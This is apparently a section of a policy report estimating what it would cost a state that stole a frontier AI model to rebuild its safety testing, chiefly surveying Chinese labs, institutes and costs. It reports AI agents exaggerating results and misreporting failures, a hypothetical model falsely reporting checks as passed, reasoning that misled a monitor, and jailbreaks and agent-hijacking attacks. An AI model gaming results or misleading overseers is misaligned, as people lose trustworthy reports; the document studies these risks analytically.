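ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has announced the most about its safety staff. In August 2026 it reportedly created a top-level department for AI data and safety, equal in rank to its AI research unit, Seed, according to TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026). Two months later Seed set up its own department, Model-Alignment & Preparedness. TechNode's *ByteDance’s Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026) reports that Yan Lin will lead it and that its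 first members will come from Seed's Responsible AI and Chat teams. Seed also advertised for ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California, and promised them computing power comparable to what its frontier model teams have, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026).

The new department at ByteDance's Seed lab works on safety evaluations, alignment training, protective systems and risk monitoring, which cover most of what a thief would have to rebuild. But it was less than two months old in early December 2026. According to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026), the Chinese newspaper The Paper called Seed the first frontier lab in China with such a department. If that is right, the other Chinese frontier labs either spread this work among other teams or do little of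 it.

DeepSeek has worked on reward hacking, in which models take shortcuts in training. In October 2026, Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that studies and tests AI safety, covered DeepSeek's methods for reducing reward hacking in agents. This experience would be very useful to a thief, because the accounting model's false reports began with a training exercise that rewarded the wrong thing.

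Chinese labs also face a lot of reward hacking. CMLKevin and Sun write that two-thirds of the training exercises Xiaomi published with its MiMo v2.6 model leaked information through their logs of code changes. An agent that read those logs might not need to solve the problem. CMLKevin and Sun conclude from conversations with employees that labs assign too few people to finding such flaws.

Several Chinese companies became more open about safety in the autumn of 2026. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes an 81-page system card that Tencent published with its Hy4 model. The card included independent tests of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek paid an outside group to assess whether its V4 Pro model could escape human control, and Moonshot AI reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.AI (Zhipu) reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 before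 releasing its weights in stages.

These steps break with past practice. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases, apparently all Chinese, between 2021 and mid-September 2026, which found that developers had published a safety report with only 3.6% of them (about 31). Companies can test a model without publishing the results, so the figure probably understates how much testing they did. Still, an engineer at a company that has never written a system card may never have had to assemble a full profile of a model's behaviour.

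### Institutes and universities

Much of the more advanced safety work takes place outside the companies. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, developed a framework with Concordia AI for judging severe risks from frontier models. The lab's researchers test models for seven of these risks, including cyber offence, strategic deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. For each, they set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line that no model should cross. A model below the yellow line can be used routinely with monitoring. One between the lines needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and one beyond the red line should be suspended. No model crossed a red line in the first round of tests.

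A later round added 17 complex hacking scenarios and a study of how agents go wrong as they expand their own memory and tools. The researchers also found that a model could become dishonest in unrelated areas when only 1 to 5% of its data was bad. A ministry that retrained a stolen model on its own files might easily include that share of false or misleading documents, and at least one group in China knows to test for the resulting dishonesty.

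The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, tests other organisations' models. In July 2025 it published safety results for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. It rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low risk, nine as medium and two as high. The tests looked at how the models handled coding requests, which is only part of what a behavioural profile needs to cover.

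In February 2026 CAICT released its AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, which added deception, loss of control, model self-awareness, dangerous misuse and agent safety to the areas it covers. But Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* notes that the tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of these areas, and that it was unclear when the rest would follow. CAICT has therefore chosen what to measure, but it may have little experience measuring deception.

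The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), is a network of existing institutions. Later that year it hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Its member institutions presumably employ most of its technical experts, whereas the UK AI Security Institute employs its own testers. A state could use CnAISDA to find experts, but adding them to a national headcount that already includes its member institutions' staff would count many people twice.

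Universities supply most of the research. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia AI's *State of AI Safety in China* (July 2026) counted 57 papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. Concordia AI identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities, and found that Shanghai AI Lab had helped write about one paper in ten. Two years earlier, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) had counted nearly 15 papers a month and 11 key groups. Concordia AI may have changed what it counts, but that alone would not explain a nearly fourfold rise in papers.

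Recent papers cover all three bodies of knowledge that a thief would have to rebuild. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) summarises several of them:

| Work | What it did | Where a thief could use it |
|---|---|---|
| SkillJect | Hijacked coding agents automatically, with 95% success across four models, compared with 11% for a simple attack | Red-teaming |
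| AutoControl Arena, from Fudan University | Generated test settings in which files and tools run as real code and an AI model writes the dialogue | Behavioural profile |
| A study by Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile | Put ten models in dilemmas where only a harmful act would finish the task, and found misconduct rates above 65% in eight | Behavioural profile |
| AgentDoG, from Shanghai AI Lab | Released monitors that flag unsafe agent behaviour and explain where it came from | Filters |
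| AIR, from Tianjin University | Detected agent failures, guided recovery and wrote new rules, with over 90% success | Filters and limits |

Other groups study how to restore a model's safety after retraining has weakened it, a problem that a thief would almost certainly have. Researchers at Zhejiang University published a method for repairing a retrained model's safety with a single example, and a team at Peking University worked on reactivating safety mechanisms that later training had hidden. If these methods work on a frontier model, a ministry that had weakened a stolen model's safety by retraining it could restore some of the developer's fixes without knowing what they were.

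Chinese researchers may be better prepared for this work than the number of safety staff suggests. Chinese companies release many strong models with open weights, so these researchers have years of practice with full access to models they did not train. But they usually study one fault per paper and move on once they have shown that a method works. They rarely have to decide whether a model is fit for a ministry to use next month.

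A lack of money limits how many independent researchers in China can work on safety full time. EconoTimes cites Nick Corvino, who wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk that they have "basically no money" and few established jobs to move into. Chinese law requires foreign non-profits that want to fund them to register an office or send the money through a Chinese partner. A state project would have its own budget, but the earlier lack of funding would leave it with fewer experienced researchers to hire.

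### What carries over from content control

Chinese companies have much more practice at controlling what their models say about politics. The law requires it, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, tests for it. Party definitions of safety make up a substantial part of those tests, according to Lingua Sinica's *china chatbot 26*. A 2024 technical document from TC260, China's main standards body for AI safety, calls for companies to keep at least 2,000 test questions and for their models to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions they shouldn't answer.

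Chinese AI companies are good at censoring their models. ChinaTalk's *censorships impact on chinas chatbots* found that the controls restricted what leading Chinese models would say without stopping them from answering open-ended questions. To do this, staff have to write test questions, grade answers, build filters and train a model to refuse some things but not others. They could use the same skills on a stolen model, though each skill covers only part of the safety work.

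| Skill from content control | Use on a stolen model | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Writing forbidden questions and grading the answers | Red-teaming for misuse | Specialists who can judge answers about weapons or hacking |
| Building classifiers for live traffic | Filters on inputs and outputs | Labelled examples of harmful actions by agents |
| Training a model to refuse | Light repairs | Checks that the training hasn't merely hidden the fault |
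| Reviewing logs of user conversations | Monitored use | Practice at following an agent through a long task |

A censor can recognise a forbidden sentence by reading it, but a deceptive sentence can look ordinary. If a model falsely reports that an accounting check passed, the reviewer has to compare the report with the real result. An agent can also do harm without writing anything objectionable. In CAICT's first results for 2026, agents running on users' own devices seldom produced harmful content, but many struggled to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

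Content rules could even make deception harder to find. CAICT and Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, read the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model and found that 6% of it touched on sensitive categories, which they called a new type of content security risk. It's useful that Chinese testers read a model's reasoning at all. But if a company had to remove sensitive material from the reasoning, it might train the model to leave it out. Google's accident with Gemini suggests the model could then hide other things too.

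It is uncertain whether Chinese companies train models this way. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies' safety practices, Z.AI, at least, said it supports caution about training that could teach a model to hide its reasoning.

### How Chinese companies and models score

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. For the summer 2026 edition of its index, seven outside experts graded nine companies, three of them Chinese, on evidence gathered up to 3 June. Anthropic had the highest overall grade.

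| Area | Anthropic | Z.AI | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ | D- | D- | F |
| Risk assessment | C+ | F | F | F |
| Current harms | B- | C- | C- | D- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | D- | D- | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | F | D- | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | D | D | D- |

All three Chinese companies did best in the current harms category, which includes benchmarks for refusing harmful requests. They failed risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities and access for outside testers. This is roughly what one would expect from companies with long experience in content control. The American company xAI and the French company Mistral also received an F overall, so the Chinese companies aren't unusual in failing.

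The index is a poor measure of skill because its experts worked mostly from public documents. The institute says it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't answer its survey. The index doesn't cover Tencent or ByteDance, and its evidence predates Tencent's system card and ByteDance's new department.

Z.AI did answer, and described more capacity than its grade suggests. It said it had tested its ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours, held a live emergency drill in the past year and kept an incident team on call day and night. It said it had also trained a model to be better at deception or autonomous action, to learn how dangerous it could become. OpenAI said it had not run tests of this kind on GPT-5.5, and considered them unnecessary for a model whose weights it doesn't release. The institute could not verify any company's answers.

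Direct tests of models provide firmer evidence. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports FAR.AI's attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026. The model refused every harmful request that the testers made plainly, but each of their three attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time in every field, from biological weapons to terrorism. The attacks took 15, 45 and 150 minutes and needed no advanced skill. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

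Someone had already published the 15-minute attack on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on the successor. A developer that reran known attacks on each new model would have caught it. UK AISI's test of GPT-5.5, which took six hours, differed in too many ways for an exact comparison.

A stolen American model would still refuse the requests it refused before the theft, so it would not share DeepSeek's weaknesses. But those weaknesses are relevant to how thoroughly a Chinese lab would test the stolen model and fix any problems it found.

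Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitor compares models from many developers over time. An earlier round, described in *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, gave each model a risk index in four fields. The highest recorded index in each field had risen over the previous year, by 17% for chemical risks, 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biological risks and 50% for loss of control. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low indices. The cyber offence indices of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax peaked early and then fell, so these Chinese developers can apparently reduce a measured risk.

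In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched a second version of the monitor on 19 July, and in August it reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of the rise may come from the new version, if it included harder tests. Because the monitor also covers American models, these overall trends can't be attributed to Chinese labs alone.

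### Lack of skill or lack of priority?

Weak safeguards could mean that Chinese labs don't know how to build better ones, or that they have decided not to spend the time. The difference matters for a state that stole a model, because it could order a lab to take safety seriously and work could start almost immediately, but the order wouldn't give the staff experience they lacked.

DeepSeek seems to have left the jailbreak unpatched because fixing it was a low priority. Testing a new model against a published attack takes no special skill, and DeepSeek has some of the best AI engineers in China. The company also had little reason to fix it, because it releases its weights openly and anyone who has them can easily remove the model's refusals. Stronger refusals would mainly protect the users of DeepSeek's own service.

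Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as a regulatory requirement and seldom as a research goal of their own. CMLKevin and Sun write that project leaders want senior researchers to work on capabilities, and that the labs think they would lose too much by slowing development. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised the three companies for "complete passivity" in leaving the most serious risks to the government.

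For a long time, the Chinese government asked labs for little safety work. Regulators have concentrated on whether AI output complies with the state's content rules, according to the Asia Society. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report from a major state-affiliated think tank that ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. A lab that based its priorities on such documents would have worked on other problems instead.

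Lack of skill is also a plausible explanation. If resistance to attack comes mostly from engineering effort, as Davies found, much of that effort goes into building archives, attacker models and working habits. A team of five to ten people can't have built up many of these. Lack of priority also leads to lack of skill over time, because a lab that has never searched a million transcripts for a rare fault will have nobody who knows how to do it.

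Some Chinese experts blame American export controls on chips for leaving labs with less computing for safety tests, the Asia Society reports. This is plausible for work that needs a lot of computing, such as monitoring on OpenAI's scale, which a lab short of chips might well skip. But a chip shortage can't explain a failure to try one known jailbreak, which takes little computing. The shortage also wouldn't necessarily hold back a state project, because a state with enough computers to run a stolen frontier model could set some aside for testing.

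Lack of priority probably explains most of the weakness against low-effort attacks, and a determined state could correct it quickly. Both explanations seem to apply to deception and to how agents behave in long tasks. American companies have struggled with these problems despite having larger teams and more records, so a Chinese team that began to take them seriously should expect slow progress.

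Priorities are also changing. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, from September 2026, explicitly covers loss of control, and officials have announced plans for a law on the whole life cycle of AI. Thorbecke argues that the Communist Party has its own reason to care, because autonomous machines could threaten its grip on power. This concern would be stronger for a stolen model, because a foreign company had trained its behavior.

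### Who would be allowed near the model

A country's safety experts are of little use to a state that steals a model but can't tell them about the theft. An intelligence service that obtained the weights might keep them to itself, or share them only with the army, to limit the risk of exposure.

Many of the best-qualified people would be hard to bring into a project built on a stolen model. Their outside contacts help make them good at their work, but a security officer would see each one as a possible leak. Most of the key research groups are at universities, where researchers publish, teach and often work with foreigners. ByteDance is hiring for its new department in California as well as in China, and wants to work with outside researchers and evaluators. Concordia AI holds workshops with the Carnegie Endowment and with groups at Oxford.

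In March 2026, TC260 set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab. Its vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which foreign analysts have long linked to the Ministry of State Security. Police and security bodies therefore help write China's AI safety standards and know which civilians are good at the work.

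The security services have also begun to study agents. After the agent program OpenClaw spread quickly in China in early 2026, the Ministry of State Security published a guide to using it safely and warned that it could spread misinformation. The national cybersecurity emergency team warned about hijacking, malicious add-ons and agents that misunderstand their users. Writing such warnings takes much less expertise than auditing a frontier model for deception, but the people who wrote them would at least recognise some of the dangers.

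A secret project could also use civilian experts without telling them about the stolen model. It could ask Shanghai AI Lab for new deception tests, let the lab develop them on an open-weight model, and then run them on the stolen one. Tests are easy to move between organisations, and many of the Chinese tools are already public.

The difficulty would be interpreting the results. Suppose the accounting model passed nearly every deception test but behaved oddly in a few. The tests' designers might see at once that the model had recognised that a ledger was invented, or that the grader had misread a table. The intelligence officers running the tests might not, and they couldn't send the designers the transcripts without revealing a model whose style and abilities the designers might recognise.

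A state could instead give a few civilian experts security clearance. Ten people would be enough for an audit like Anthropic's, though not for the long period of monitored use that exposed Mythos Preview's rarest faults. But the field is small, so colleagues might notice if several leading researchers stopped publishing at the same time. Those researchers would also lose touch with the open discussions where people report new attacks and failures.

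The state could instead give the model to a large company. This would provide the most staff and computers, but it would also involve the most people who might reveal the theft, and a company with customers and employees abroad would risk sanctions if the theft became known. The state might reduce some of these risks by presenting the model as a domestic one. Safety testers would be hard to deceive, since their job is to notice unusual things about a model and ask which training caused them.

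China may be getting used to tighter control of strong models. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a July 2026 Reuters report that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. If labs kept their own best models behind security clearances, more civilian experts would already have clearance, and a stolen model would stand out less.

### Chinese military laboratories

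If the army received the model, it would need its own testers. At least some military researchers know about AI safety. In January 2026 a team at the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the People's Liberation Army, published a paper that combines jailbreak defence with unlearning. Concordia AI's survey of recent Chinese work includes the paper alongside others from civilian universities.

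In 2024, researchers linked to China's army described adapting the weights of an early version of Llama, Meta's open model, to answer military questions. They did this without Meta's help, as a state that stole a model would have to, but Meta had published far more about Llama than developers publish about closed models.

Neither paper shows how the army tests the models it uses. Armies usually keep such tests secret, so the number of published papers would be a poor guide to its capacity. It is unclear whether the army has people who could audit a frontier agent for deception, or how much its commanders would listen to them.

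Public statements about military AI concern how it is used rather than labs' safety staff and methods. After talks between Presidents Trump and Xi in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Such a rule would limit the harm a faulty model could do by itself, but not the harm if an officer believed a false report from it.

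Civilian companies might supply the missing expertise. According to the Future of Life Institute, the United States alleges that leading Chinese AI companies have military ties, which Alibaba Cloud and Z.AI deny. Even a company that did work for the army would not necessarily lend it safety staff, and a safety team of five to ten people would have few to spare.

### Russia, the Gulf states, North Korea and Iran

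Other states would start with different strengths, and it is harder to say how many qualified people they have. In Russia, the state-controlled bank Sber and the technology company Yandex have built their own large language models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, and released the weights of some versions. Their engineers therefore know how to train and adjust a model, but this doesn't show how well they could find a hidden fault in a stronger model trained by someone else.

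The Gulf states have money and access to advanced chips. In Abu Dhabi, the Technology Innovation Institute publishes the Falcon family of open-weight models, and the AI company G42 published a safety framework for frontier models in 2025. Researchers at the emirate's AI university also work on model safety. These organisations recruit heavily from abroad, which would help them staff an open safety team but make it much harder to staff a secret one.

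North Korea and Iran are better known for using other countries' models than for building their own. OpenAI and Google have reported that groups linked to the two governments used American chatbots to support hacking or influence operations. Such groups may be good at getting around a model's refusals, which is part of red-teaming but would be less useful in a behavioural audit.

A small team in any of these countries could save time with public tools, such as Anthropic's Petri and the monitors from Shanghai AI Lab, and could use the stolen model to run them. The team would still need people who could tell when the tools were wrong. A state with few such people might have to recruit them abroad and trust foreigners with the secret of the theft.

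## What the whole job would cost in staff, money and time

To rebuild the safety knowledge for a stolen model, a state would have to pay for experts' time, computing for tests and retraining, and months of monitored use. There seems to be no public budget for the whole job, but prices exist for many of its parts.

### What large tests cost

The best public figures come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects many of these figures. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents under common conditions, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs across nine models, or about $1.84 per run. A thief has only one model to test, and one model's share is about 2,400 runs and $4,400. Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos Preview had about as many sessions as that one-model share has runs.

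A single run gives little information about reliability. On one customer-service benchmark, success fell from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when the agent had to succeed on all eight attempts. Running the whole leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000. The software around the model also affects the cost, which varied 33-fold on identical tasks in one comparison.

On older benchmarks that ask a model single questions, testers can cut more than 99% of the computing and still rank models in nearly the same order. When they test agents, they can cut only half to about 70%. Even that saving would be of limited use to a thief, who needs to know how often the stolen model fails rather than how it ranks against others.

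The tests also go wrong. Hugging Face reports that faults in the test environment occurred in roughly 40% of runs on two benchmarks. On the original version of another benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. Someone has to find these problems before the scores mean anything, so the work requires expensive staff even when the computing is cheap.

Cottier's 2025 talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimated that thorough and timely tests of new capabilities would cost "perhaps on the order of millions of dollars per year". It also found that the price of a given level of ability falls by a factor of 9 to 900 each year. Much of that fall probably comes from newer models that do the same work more efficiently. A state that stole a model could use these newer models to audit it, but would still have to run the stolen model at full size.

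Spending too little on tests can also make a model look less capable than it is, as the UK AI Security Institute cautioned in July (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). The problem seems to be growing, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

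### A state body that built the skill

The UK AI Security Institute is the best comparison for a state that starts with no testers. Britain announced it in November 2023, after a smaller taskforce had spent a few months preparing. In May 2024 the institute published its first test results, which showed that five language models were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks. By the summer of 2025 it was finding universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's best-defended systems. So it took about six months to produce its first results and nearly two years to become good at breaking well-defended systems.

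Britain's science ministry plans to give AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million (about $80 million) for each of the next four years (DSIT, 2025). AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, in addition to its policy, operations and strategy teams. A budget of £60 million is therefore at most £600,000 a year per technical employee, and that also has to cover computing and everyone else's pay.

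The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that institute staff below the senior leaders earn up to £145,000, and that many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. The institute released its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, a speed that a new team couldn't have matched on any budget.

The institute resembles a thief in one respect, because developers don't tell its researchers how they train their models. But it had advantages that a secret project would lack. It could recruit openly, and its leaders came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Oxford and GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Developers also gave it special access and repaired the faults it found, so it never had to fix them itself.

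A smaller budget can still pay for useful security testing. The institute's American counterpart, CAISI, will receive only about $10 million in 2026, The New York Times reports, and its experts worked out how to take over the computers that ChatGPT Agent was using.

Leading developers don't seem to publish headcounts for their safety teams, which makes it hard to compare those teams with these bodies. Their spending on computing for safety is just as unclear. METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the review midway, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

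### An estimate for each level

The figures in this part are this report's own estimates, built from the following prices:

- An expert costs $300,000 a year. This is the institute's top ordinary salary, about $195,000, plus an allowance for vetting, offices and support.
- An agent run or a real task costs between $2 and $20. The low figure matches the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, and the high one allows for longer tasks.
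- A large automated search for attacks costs $1 million, roughly what OpenAI's search for GPT-5.6 would cost at rental prices.
- A deep repair by reinforcement learning costs between $500,000 and $1 million, which is three to six times the ideal figure of $170,000.
- Monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, as OpenAI estimates for its own system.

The amounts of each input are less certain than the prices.

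| Input | Closed setting | Wide deployment | Equal to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 10 for three months to 20 for six months: $0.75m to $3m | 50 for one year to 100 for two years: $15m to $60m | 200 for three years to 400 for six years: $180m to $720m |
| Tests | 50,000 to 100,000 runs and at most one attack search: $0.1m to $3m | 1 to 2 million runs and 1 to 10 attack searches: $3m to $50m | 20 million runs: $40m to $400m |
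| Retraining | At most one deep repair: up to $1m | 10 to 50 deep repairs: $5m to $50m | 100 to 500 deep repairs: $50m to $500m |
| Monitored use | One to three months with 50 to 1,000 officials: up to $2.4m | Six to 18 months with 1,000 officials: $0.5m to $15m | 20 million tasks: $8m to $80m |

Tests, repairs and monitored use can overlap, so the total time is shorter than the sum of the parts.

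| Level | Total cost | Time | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed setting | $1m to $9m | Three to six months | Limits on use and human checks will catch what the tests miss |
| Wide deployment | $24m to $175m | One to two years | The state can find 50 to 100 people with the right experience |
| Equal to the developer | $280m to $1.7bn | Three to six years, if ever | Outsiders can work out the reasons for fixes without the training logs |

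The estimate for a closed setting starts from Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview, which took enough expert hours to occupy ten people for about two weeks. The rest of the three to six months is for writing scenarios, building software, learning how the model behaves and watching it do real work. The state's spending will buy very little safety if officials trust the model's output too much.

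The estimate for wide deployment is based on the UK institute, whose planned budget over two years is about $160 million, near the top of the range. A thief could skip the institute's other research but would have to build filters and repairs, which the institute leaves to developers. These differences may roughly cancel out, but the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

The last row is close to guesswork. Its 20 million tasks match the low end of what OpenAI has monitored, and a state would need about 1,300 to 2,700 officials to produce that many in three to six years. But the state could not learn from any number of tasks which fixes the developer tried and dropped. To find out, it might have to repeat large parts of the original training, which could push the cost well above $1.7 billion.

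The totals exclude the computers that run the model for ordinary work and the pay of the officials who use it, since the state would want to pay for those anyway. The prices are British and American. A Chinese project would probably pay its engineers less and might pay more for chips.

### How much of the work AI could do

The stolen model or a domestic one could do some of this work, such as writing scenarios, playing the user in an audit, sorting transcripts and drafting training examples. Anthropic uses its models for all of these tasks, so the expert hours in the estimate already reflect a good deal of AI help. Lowering the estimate because of that help would count the same saving twice.

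The best evidence on how much further AI might speed up the work concerns model development as a whole. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR uses internal data and staff interviews to estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, which would make the speed-up from AI alone about 1.8-fold.

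This number is uncertain. The estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other developers, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also points out that the evidence comes largely from tasks with clear answers. Much safety work has no clear answer. A program can check whether code runs, but a person often has to decide whether a model's odd remark in a long transcript matters.

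The work that AI can't speed up soon becomes the limit. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, makes this argument about programming: if the rest of a project is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only so far. The same reasoning applies to an audit. If AI makes a share a of the work s times faster, the whole job speeds up by:

1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

Suppose that writing scenarios and sorting transcripts take 60% of the experts' time, and AI does this part ten times faster. The whole job would then go about 2.2 times faster. Even if this part took no time, the job would go only 2.5 times faster, because people would still have to do the other 40%.

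Recent tests show why people would have to do this work. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave models its own everyday work and graded the results by the standards it applies to staff. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested in November met the standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In research tasks, the models often kept their first attempt and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would be a problem if they were used as auditors.

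*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an error from the October round that would be especially damaging in a safety test. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. An AI auditor that made the same mistake with a stolen model might count every missing answer as a refusal and conclude that the model was unusually cautious.

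AI agents have also done poorly at the kind of research that repairs sometimes need. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 chip-hours each to invent a better post-training method, then compared their results with those of a recent paper that neither model had seen. Allowing for its slower training, Sol achieved at most 15% of the paper's improvement, and Fable 5 achieved none (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

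Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 privately described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Reruns could also exaggerate a repair to the accounting model, which makes about 20 false reports in 400 provoked runs. If an agent retrained it ten times with a useless method, the best attempt would typically show about 13 false reports by chance. An official who saw only that result would think the agent had removed a third of the fault.

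This was one task with one target paper, and Owen and Bye stress that newer models are improving very quickly. Most repairs also use known methods rather than new ones. But later models that had probably seen the paper in training still failed to match it fully, so carrying out a known idea was difficult for them too. For now, AI should save a thief a lot of labour on routine testing and much less on deciding what the tests mean.

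### Using the model to assess itself

A thief that used the stolen model as its auditor would be trusting a model it had not yet assessed. If the audit found no faults, the audited model might have none, or the auditor might have missed faults that it shared.

Suppose the treasury asks a copy of the accounting model to read 3,000 transcripts by Friday and confirm that it has checked them all, but some files fail to load. In this situation the model reports checks as passed when they weren't, so the copy may well report that all 3,000 are clean. This could happen without the model having hidden aims. If it did have them, the copy reading the transcripts might also recognise what the other copy was doing and choose not to report it.

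When Anthropic let Mythos Preview help evaluate itself, it also used an older model whose weaknesses it had had months to learn. A state that stole the model could similarly use a domestic model that its engineers already knew well.

How much a second model helps depends on whether it misses the same things. If each model overlooks a share m of the bad transcripts, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both overlook is:

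m² + ρm(1 − m)

If m is 30% and the two models' misses are uncorrelated, both models miss the same 9% of cases. If the correlation is 0.5, both miss almost 20%, so adding the second model removes only about a third of the first model's misses.

If China stole Claude, it would have a particular reason to worry about its judges making the same mistakes. US agencies allege that some Chinese models learned from Claude's answers. Such a model might share some of Claude's blind spots, which would make it a poor second judge of the stolen model. An older model, or one from a developer that had not copied Claude, might be weaker overall but still catch more of what the first judge missed.

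The state can test an auditor by hiding 100 transcripts that people already know to be bad among ordinary ones. If the auditor flags 70 of them, it misses about 30% of faults of that kind, give or take nine percentage points. People can then read a random sample of the transcripts that both models passed. If they read 300 and find nothing wrong, probably fewer than 1% of all the passed transcripts are bad. At 20 minutes each, reading 300 would take 100 hours.

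These checks catch only faults that the readers can recognise. The state should also give the second model the altered files and payments, not just the first model's account of them, because such an account can mislead a monitor, as Mythos 5's reasoning did. However many models the state adds, it still needs people to compare the results with the facts, and they need to know what a bad transcript looks like.

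### Knowledge that comes only with practice

Sociologists distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which people mostly gain by doing the work themselves or alongside someone who knows how. *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, applies this distinction, drawn from Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, to the spread of nuclear weapons.

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that tacit knowledge was crucial to designing nuclear weapons. It concludes that if design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old designers, the weapons would in an important sense be uninvented. A country that wanted them again would have to do something like reinventing them, even if it had the documents.

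An article in The Independent described how the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. People outside a field often underestimate the work it involves, and a state that had read every published system card might do the same with safety work.

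The Soviet atomic bomb project shows how far theft can shorten such a project. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949, a little over four years later. Its scientists repeated many of the American measurements and calculations, partly because they couldn't be sure the stolen information was right. A state that stole the developer's safety files would be wise to rerun some of the tests for the same reason.

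But the Soviet Union spent much of the four years finding uranium, building reactors and producing plutonium. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists what a nuclear state needs, including nuclear material, processing plants, several kinds of specialist and a test site. A state that steals weights gets a finished product and needs only computers to run it. The Soviet case is therefore good evidence that stolen secrets don't remove the need for work, but it is a weak basis for estimating how long the work on a stolen model would take.

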